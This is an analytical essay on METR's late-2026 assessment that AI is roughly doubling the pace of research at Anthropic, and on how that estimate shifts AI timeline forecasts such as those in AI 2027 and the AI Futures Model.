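Two months after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that gain would have taken six months. A trend line that bends at Opus 4.6 rises by 67.4 points a year afterwards, more than four times the earlier rate, but that slope depends heavily on one strong release. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could treat Mythos as a single step up and see no other change in the rate.

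Evidence from later models may not quickly settle whether AI has already sped up AI progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the resulting report at length, the company gave METR:

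- test scores for unreleased models
- past figures for algorithmic efficiency and training compute
- records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic withheld a few items.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that the scores include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Unreleased models are one reason the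 public trend can look steady while progress inside the company accelerates.

METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project hold this view.

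The finding surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR is therefore unlikely to have found an acceleration just because it was looking for one.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the present acceleration comes from AI, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. The 80 percent applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace. AI has then sped up research by a factor of 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The table applies the same share to METR's low and high figures.

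| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without the added AI help | Research speedup from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

These speedups could be slightly too low, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

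The argument from duration is weaker than it sounds, because a new approach can lead to improvements for years, even if a single new dataset might bring one quick gain. This happened with reasoning models after 2024, as researchers kept finding ways to get more from reinforcement learning. If Anthropic found a similarly productive approach in late 2025, its models could still be improving faster a year later without much help from AI. METR may have evidence against this, but the public can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

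It is also hard to separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power for experiments. If a company gives its researchers both more chips and better agents, they can run more experiments, and the agents can make use of the extra chips. Suppose that agents alone would raise the pace to 1.2 times the old level, extra chips alone would do the same, and both together would double it. Removing either one would then eliminate 80 percent of the gain, so 80 percent could be attributed to the agents or to the chips. An estimate of AI's share therefore needs to specify what else is held constant.

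### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out what METR's estimate would imply about researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

In Cotra's calculation, AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to supply two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, since METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not account for all of the change.

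Algorithmic progress also depends on experiments, so researchers' own work has to speed up by more than the progress itself. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times as fast then requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

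Cotra thinks the present figure is closer to ten, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose, in the earlier model of the feedback loop, that research effort triples every year, algorithmic efficiency normally triples too, and the elasticities are 0.4 for past discoveries and 0.6 for research effort. If AI suddenly made algorithmic progress three times as fast but never became any more useful after that, progress a year later would be only about 1.5 times as fast as it would have been without the boost. To sustain the faster pace, AI would have to keep making researchers more productive.

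Ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls about their best internal model. METR gives those polls little weight, so the agreement is weak evidence. If METR's low estimate of 1.3 is right, researchers need far less help, and most employees greatly overestimate their gains.

### Why the true figure could be lower or higher

The AECI mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest for companies to train models on. If Anthropic has become much better at training for such tasks, its models' scores could accelerate more than their usefulness. According to Infobae, METR recognizes this risk and adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

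A slow starting period makes any later speedup look larger. If a score rises by 15 points a year and then by 28.5, it is rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If 15 was unusually low and 19 would have been normal, it is rising only 1.5 times as fast as normal. The 95 percent confidence interval covers errors in fitting the trend, but not uncertainty about which period makes a fair comparison.

METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. AI systems are taking over more research tasks, which could speed up progress further.

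In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work to argue that benchmarks are misleading. He wrote that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart or *AI 2027* implied. He made little or no use of Anthropic's data because the company had not published comparable detail.

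Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat AECI points as a measure of useful work. But Naam compares OpenAI's agents with a forecast, while METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with its past progress. OpenAI's agents could fall short of a steep forecast and still be improving twice as fast as they did in 2024. Checking this would require OpenAI's records of similar tasks from 2024, when its agents could do little of this work.

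Conflicts of interest could bias the figures in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. But crossing its own threshold for accelerated progress would commit the company to stronger protections. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to models.

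The redactions are a bigger problem for outsiders. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who read it might not have agreed with METR.

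Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speedup would help competitors speed up too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

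### What the companies have declared

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
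- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development, Rodriguez explains.

Anthropic's estimates came close to this threshold over the summer and autumn of 2026.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | AI makes research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
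| Private version of the same report | Slightly below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, from AECI scores, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

These figures are not directly comparable, since some describe the effect of AI and others the total change in pace. Still, the public August report gave a more definite answer than Anthropic had given in private. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL.

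METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

A few days before METR published this review on November 5, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It did so in an updated S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic had not found any current model over the threshold and was still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had not always recognized a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again.

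Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but whether it is right depends on the starting period. If progress was faster in an earlier period than between March 2024 and October 2025, doubling the 2024–2025 rate would not be enough. The policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company could cross the threshold before observing a full year at the doubled pace. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

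OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. Its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that level. The rating is about what a model can do and doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research now goes.

### Which skeptical arguments this weakens

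METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the view that AI assistance makes researchers feel productive but leaves the pace of progress unchanged. It also weakens the claim that AI must do whole research projects alone before it can speed up progress. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR, as quoted in The Indian Express, sees "some signs" that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

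If METR's central estimate is right, the finding is also relevant to computing power. The table shows how much faster researchers would have to work to double or triple the rate of algorithmic progress. It uses the production function from the section on experiment compute, with equal weights for labor and compute, and assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before.

| Elasticity of substitution | To double algorithmic progress | To triple algorithmic progress |
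|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | not possible with any finite amount of labor | not possible |
| 0.7 | 5.4 times | 26 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |

An elasticity of 0.5 or lower would therefore contradict Cotra's reading of METR's estimate. An elasticity of 0.7, the figure skeptics took from manufacturing, would still be possible, but tripling algorithmic progress would then require more help from AI than even Anthropic's employees report.

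METR's lower figure is much easier to reconcile with a tight bottleneck. Suppose that total progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI caused 80 percent of the increase, and algorithms used to supply half of all progress. AI would then need to make algorithmic progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, that would only require researchers to work about three times as fast. Faster growth in experiment compute would also allow for a lower elasticity.

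METR looked for other obstacles and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would stop further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. The finding is some evidence against skeptics who expect a particular shortage within a year, but not against those who expect one later. Anthropic redacted the analysis that skeptics would need to judge the argument.

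People still appear to supply the most important ideas. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. But AI may let researchers test and build on their own ideas much faster. If so, the pace of progress can double for a while even though AI supplies few major ideas, but it could slow again when the existing ideas run out.

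METR's estimate does little to weaken skepticism about how broadly automated research will improve AI's abilities, because it is for well-specified tasks, which Reed would expect such research to improve first. A doubled pace also doesn't establish that the feedback loop can sustain itself. One year is a short time to tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one, especially when compute is still growing.

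The finding also covers only Anthropic. If AI caused the acceleration, other companies that make similar use of similarly capable internal models should have accelerated too. If only Anthropic did, a discovery made there would become a more likely explanation.

### What companies could disclose

Some of the data METR saw could help distinguish between these explanations. Data on algorithmic efficiency over time, split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, would show where progress sped up. If only reinforcement learning sped up, a new training method might explain most of the change. If both sped up, and companies were also cutting the cost of running older models more quickly than before, a general increase in research labor would be more plausible.

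Monthly figures for spending on AI agents would help show whether researchers adopted agents before progress sped up. If the rate of progress doubled in November 2025 but researchers hardly used agents until the following March, something else must have started the acceleration. If teams adopted agents at different times and each sped up soon afterwards, the case that AI caused the speedup would be much stronger. That comparison would also need figures for each team's experiment compute, because a team might receive more chips along with its agents.

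Anthropic also gave METR records that attribute progress to particular staff. A public version could report what share of each quarter's efficiency gains came from ideas proposed by people, proposed by AI, or developed together. Some of these judgments would be arbitrary, but a large change over several quarters would still be informative.

Companies could publish much of this without describing any method. For example, Anthropic could set its algorithmic efficiency in early 2024 to 100 and report later values on that scale, or release exact figures after a year's delay. Some commercial risk would remain, since competitors could still learn which areas were improving fastest. Mowshowitz favors the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information, including METR's full report.

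Scores on messier work would be the most useful addition to the AECI. A company could run old and new models on a fixed set of real projects and have people rate how useful each result was without knowing which model produced it. If usefulness also began to improve twice as fast after October 2025, the acceleration would extend beyond tasks that a program can check.

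## How much timeline forecasts depend on the assumed speedup

Doubling the pace of progress shortens some forecasts by a few months and others by many years. The reduction depends mainly on how far away a forecaster thinks the goal is and whether the speedup stays constant or keeps growing.

Suppose a milestone is 8 years away at today's pace. If AI makes all progress 1.5 times as fast from now on, the wait falls to 5.3 years. If the speedup starts at 1.5 and doubles every two years, the wait falls to about 3 years. For a milestone only 2 years away, the same assumptions give 1.3 and 1.1 years. The table adds a milestone 20 years away, which is about how far off full automation of remote work was in Erdil's median forecast. It also adds a case where the speedup stops growing at 3, as it might if researchers ran short of chips for experiments.

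| Wait at today's pace | Constant speedup of 1.5 | Speedup starts at 1.5 and doubles every two years | The same, but never above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 8 years | 5.3 years | 3.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 20 years | 13.3 years | 5.0 years | 7.2 years |

The growing speedup shortens the longest wait by 15 years and the shortest by less than a year. A forecast that a milestone will arrive within two years therefore barely depends on the feedback loop. Someone who would expect a 20-year wait without the speedup can't accept a growing speedup and still expect to wait decades, unless the speedup begins very late. Capping the speedup at 3 makes little difference to the 8-year milestone, because the speedup takes two years to reach the cap and the remaining distance is short by then.

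### The model behind *AI 2027*

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the "superhuman coder" in the *AI 2027* scenario would arrive. They define it as a system that would let a company use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

One forecasting method extended METR's trend in time horizons. The other, which Lifland trusted more, started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for AI to gain skills the benchmark leaves out, such as handling a huge codebase or working without a score.

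Both methods start with an estimate of how much progress is still needed, measured in months at the 2024 pace. A simulation then adds up progress day by day until it reaches that amount, with each day bringing more progress than the last as AI becomes more helpful. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more compute. In the simulation, AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half.

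They started the speedup of algorithmic progress at about 1.1. For the moment when a superhuman coder arrives, Jurkovic's median was 5.5 and Lifland's was 8.5, and Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2.5 to 40. These were judgments, since nobody could measure the effect of a system that didn't exist. A simplified version of their calculation, for a superhuman coder six years away at the 2024 pace, gives these waits:

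| Speedup of algorithmic progress when the superhuman coder arrives | Wait |
|---|---|
| No speedup at any point | 6.0 years |
| 2.5 | 4.9 years |
| 8.5 | 3.9 years |
| 40 | 3.0 years |

Removing the speedup adds about two years to the middle estimate. Raising the speedup's final value from 2.5 to 40 also changes the wait by only about two years, because the speedup stays small for much of that time and doesn't affect the half of progress that comes from compute.

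A bug in the published code gave AI assistance a larger effect than Lifland and Jurkovic intended. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the speedup in their example should have been 1.87 but was 3.06. In the six-year example, the bug would cut the wait from 3.9 to 3.1 years. They disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the model's median by about nine months.

The first version also ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI doubled research output and stayed that useful, algorithms would keep improving twice as fast forever. In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that each doubling of total research effort brought the same amount of progress. This correction alone delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon method and 8 months in the benchmark method. Together with several smaller changes, it moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to February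 2029 and his benchmark median from December 2028 to March 2030.

### titotal's critique and the reply

A month later, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model's structure as well as its parameter values in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The post noted that even the version labeled "exponential" curves upward, because the simulation adds the speedup from AI assistance to every version.

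titotal tested the speedup formula by running it backward. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster. To match the past, titotal calculated, the speedup at the arrival of a superhuman coder would have to be 1.17, which is hardly any speedup.

The bug accounts for this mismatch, so titotal had found a symptom of a real mistake. But the formula Lifland and Jurkovic meant to use never falls below 1 when run backward, so it can fit a small speedup in the past and still allow a large one later.

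titotal's other main objection was to an assumption about time horizons that has nothing to do with AI assistance. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite no matter where it started. A reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

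titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements about equally well, so the data aren't enough to tell which is right. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other reached a time horizon of only a few months.

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland conceded several mistakes, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding them. But he defended using estimates where data were missing, arguing that a forecast limited to well-measured factors would leave out some of the most important ones. He called the model the least bad one available and said the revised versions still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

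He had not looked closely at titotal's section on the speedup, but the effect of AI assistance in the model seemed intuitively reasonable to him. The bug was in that part of the calculation. Intuition was a poor check on it, because a forecaster who expects an answer between two and four years can't notice a nine-month error by intuition.

### A later model with a weaker early speedup

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced these methods in December 2025. With Lifland's median parameters, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method had given January 2027 under comparable assumptions. The project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

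| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI assistance speeds up progress less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labor | 1 year |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Three of the five years come from skeptics' objections to the feedback loop, namely that early AI systems help less than expected, improvements get harder to find, and experiments need chips. Part of the two-year delay came from fixing the bug. Disappointing new data contributed less, with slower growth in time horizons accounting for only about 0.6 years.

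The new model remained very sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating trend with a steady exponential one and changed nothing else, the model predicted the automated coder five years later, in 2034. When the time horizon instead doubled steadily every four months, which is closer to the recent rate, the predicted date was 2030.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This is a much larger effect than removing the early speedup has in the examples above. A skeptic may therefore dispute such a forecast more effectively by questioning the time-horizon trend than the feedback loop.

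### Using uplift to estimate the distance

METR's note suggests that rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range better than time horizons can. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave the most weight to such a method. The method starts with coding uplift, subtracts 1 to get the gain from AI, and assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals until AI can do all the coding.

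Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028, counting from August 2026. The table gives the wait in months from the same start date under other assumptions.

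| Present coding uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 27 |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the lower result from METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's employee survey. He based the doubling time partly on the same surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling time of about two months, but he used a longer one because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend and other researchers thought the growth was slower. The surveys could still reveal the rate of growth if employees exaggerate by a constant factor, but that rate is too high if they have come to exaggerate more as AI has become more impressive.

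The AI Futures Project says this simple method, which has no feedback loop, gives dates similar to those from its full model, which has one. That agrees with the worked example, where further acceleration had little effect on a milestone about two years away. Uplift matters here mainly because it indicates how capable AI already is.

Greenblatt has similarly said that a true fourfold gain in productivity would radically shorten his timelines. He doubted that survey figure, however, and privately estimated that AI made research labor 1.7 times as productive, an estimate Kokotajlo took into account. His forecast is unusually easy to test, because better measurements of researchers' productivity should change it considerably.

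The AI Futures Project also used time horizons and AI companies' revenue to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. All three methods gave similar results, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share the same projections for compute and research progress, and the same people chose the parameters. The project acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried to set the parameters before looking at the results.

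### Why the forecasts moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision made the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

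METR's estimate for Anthropic then caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that all of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They calculated that Anthropic had reached the 1.7-fold speedup implied by METR's figures five months earlier than it was reached in the *AI 2027* scenario.

On other measures, progress had been slower than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would have begun in late 2027 and ended in mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. The November comparison covers only the speedup from AI, so the world could be ahead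 of the scenario on that measure and behind on others.

A higher estimate of the speedup shortens a forecast in two ways. It means that AI will progress faster from here, and it suggests that AI is already more capable, which leaves less progress to make. Forecasters have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, as they would if they halved the August method's 21-month wait because the pace of progress has doubled. The surveys behind that method's five-month doubling time cover September 2025 to April 2026, when METR thinks progress at Anthropic was already faster than before, so the 21 months include some of the acceleration.

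The revision also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. At METR's low figure, the speedup from AI is only about 1.2, and the case for 2027 is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned of possible modeling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Their forecast assumes that no one deliberately slows AI development substantially.

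Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have made much of this revision months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported.

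His complaint points to a weakness in how these forecasts are updated. METR's report covered a year of progress that had already happened, and it moved the forecast by a year or more within days. If one new estimate of the speedup can do that, correcting that estimate downward could move the forecast back just as quickly.

### Forecasts without an added speedup

METR's original extrapolation extended the growth of time horizons without allowing for AI speeding up its own development. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a work-month of 160 hours from there takes 3.7 doublings, and reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, it reaches a work-month in April 2028 and a work-year in mid-2030. At the more recent rate of one doubling every four months, it reaches them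 in May 2027 and the summer of 2028.

Rejecting the feedback loop is therefore not enough to put these milestones decades away. A skeptic also has to argue that the trend will slow, or that long test tasks are a poor guide to real research. (The past trend also includes whatever help AI has already given its developers, so even this method isn't completely free of the loop.)

People who accept the trend still disagree about what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. In April 2025 Jurkovic's estimate was about 1.5 months at an 80 percent success rate, whereas Lifland's median was 10 years. The 83-fold difference adds 6.4 doublings, or 3.7 years if each takes seven months. This changes the forecast date by more than the speedup does in the six-year example.

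Cotra's 2020 report, which used the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much compute AI would need, had a median of 2050. Davidson later used the same kind of estimate but also modeled AI automating research, and got 2040. The two forecasts differ in other ways too, so modeling automation may not account for all ten years. According to the AI Futures Project, updating Davidson's model for the faster growth seen since then moves its date about another ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

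Extrapolating revenue can also give an early date without assuming anything about research. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gave this method some weight but pointed out that growth had eventually leveled off in every earlier technology sector that grew this fast.

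### If compute grows more slowly

Straight-line extrapolations assume that companies will keep increasing compute as fast as before. In 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examined what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to find better methods. The model excludes runaway progress from software alone. They concluded that growth in time horizons should be proportional to growth in compute, since both had grown at steady rates.

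Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. Compute would double half as often, so a time horizon that used to double every seven months would double every 14. The work-year milestone would then arrive in late 2034 instead of mid-2030. Using OpenAI's compute projections, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

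The assumed speedup matters most when compute growth slows. If compute and algorithms each supply half of progress, and both slow to half their old rates, the overall pace halves. If AI labor keeps algorithms improving at the old rate despite having fewer new chips, the pace falls only to 0.75 times its old level. If AI labor triples that rate, the pace rises to 1.75 times its old level, even though compute is growing half as fast. Forecasters who expect the same chip shortage can therefore give timelines many years apart if they disagree about how well AI labor can replace compute.

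The earlier *AI 2027* model had allowed for some of this by halving the rate of compute scaling from 2029, on the assumption that companies would struggle to keep raising their spending so fast. But a slowdown that starts in 2029 doesn't affect simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives earlier. It mainly makes the late dates later, which helps explain why forecasts with early medians often have very long tails. Lifland's benchmark method from May 2025, for example, had a median of March 2030 and an 80 percent range from February 2026 to 2095.

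### The chance of a threefold acceleration

Forecasters also disagree about how likely a large speedup is. In a 2025 METR pilot survey, AI experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 at 20 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 8 percent.

The 8 percent looks low given METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, made with more than two years remaining. But going from twofold to threefold is a large step. By Cotra's method, if algorithms supply half of progress, researchers must work nine times as fast to double the overall pace. To triple it, they must work 25 times as fast so that algorithms improve five times as fast.

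The probability of a speedup can matter as much as its size. Suppose someone in 2025 expected a milestone in 2037 at the normal pace. If progress became three times as fast at the start of 2029, the remaining eight years of work would take about 2.7 years, and the milestone would arrive in late 2031. A 20 percent chance of this speedup would make the average expected date about 13 months earlier, and an 8 percent chance would make it about five months earlier. The most likely date would still be 2037 in both cases, so two people could both forecast 2037 while one saw a 20 percent chance of reaching the milestone by 2032 and the other saw an 8 percent chance.
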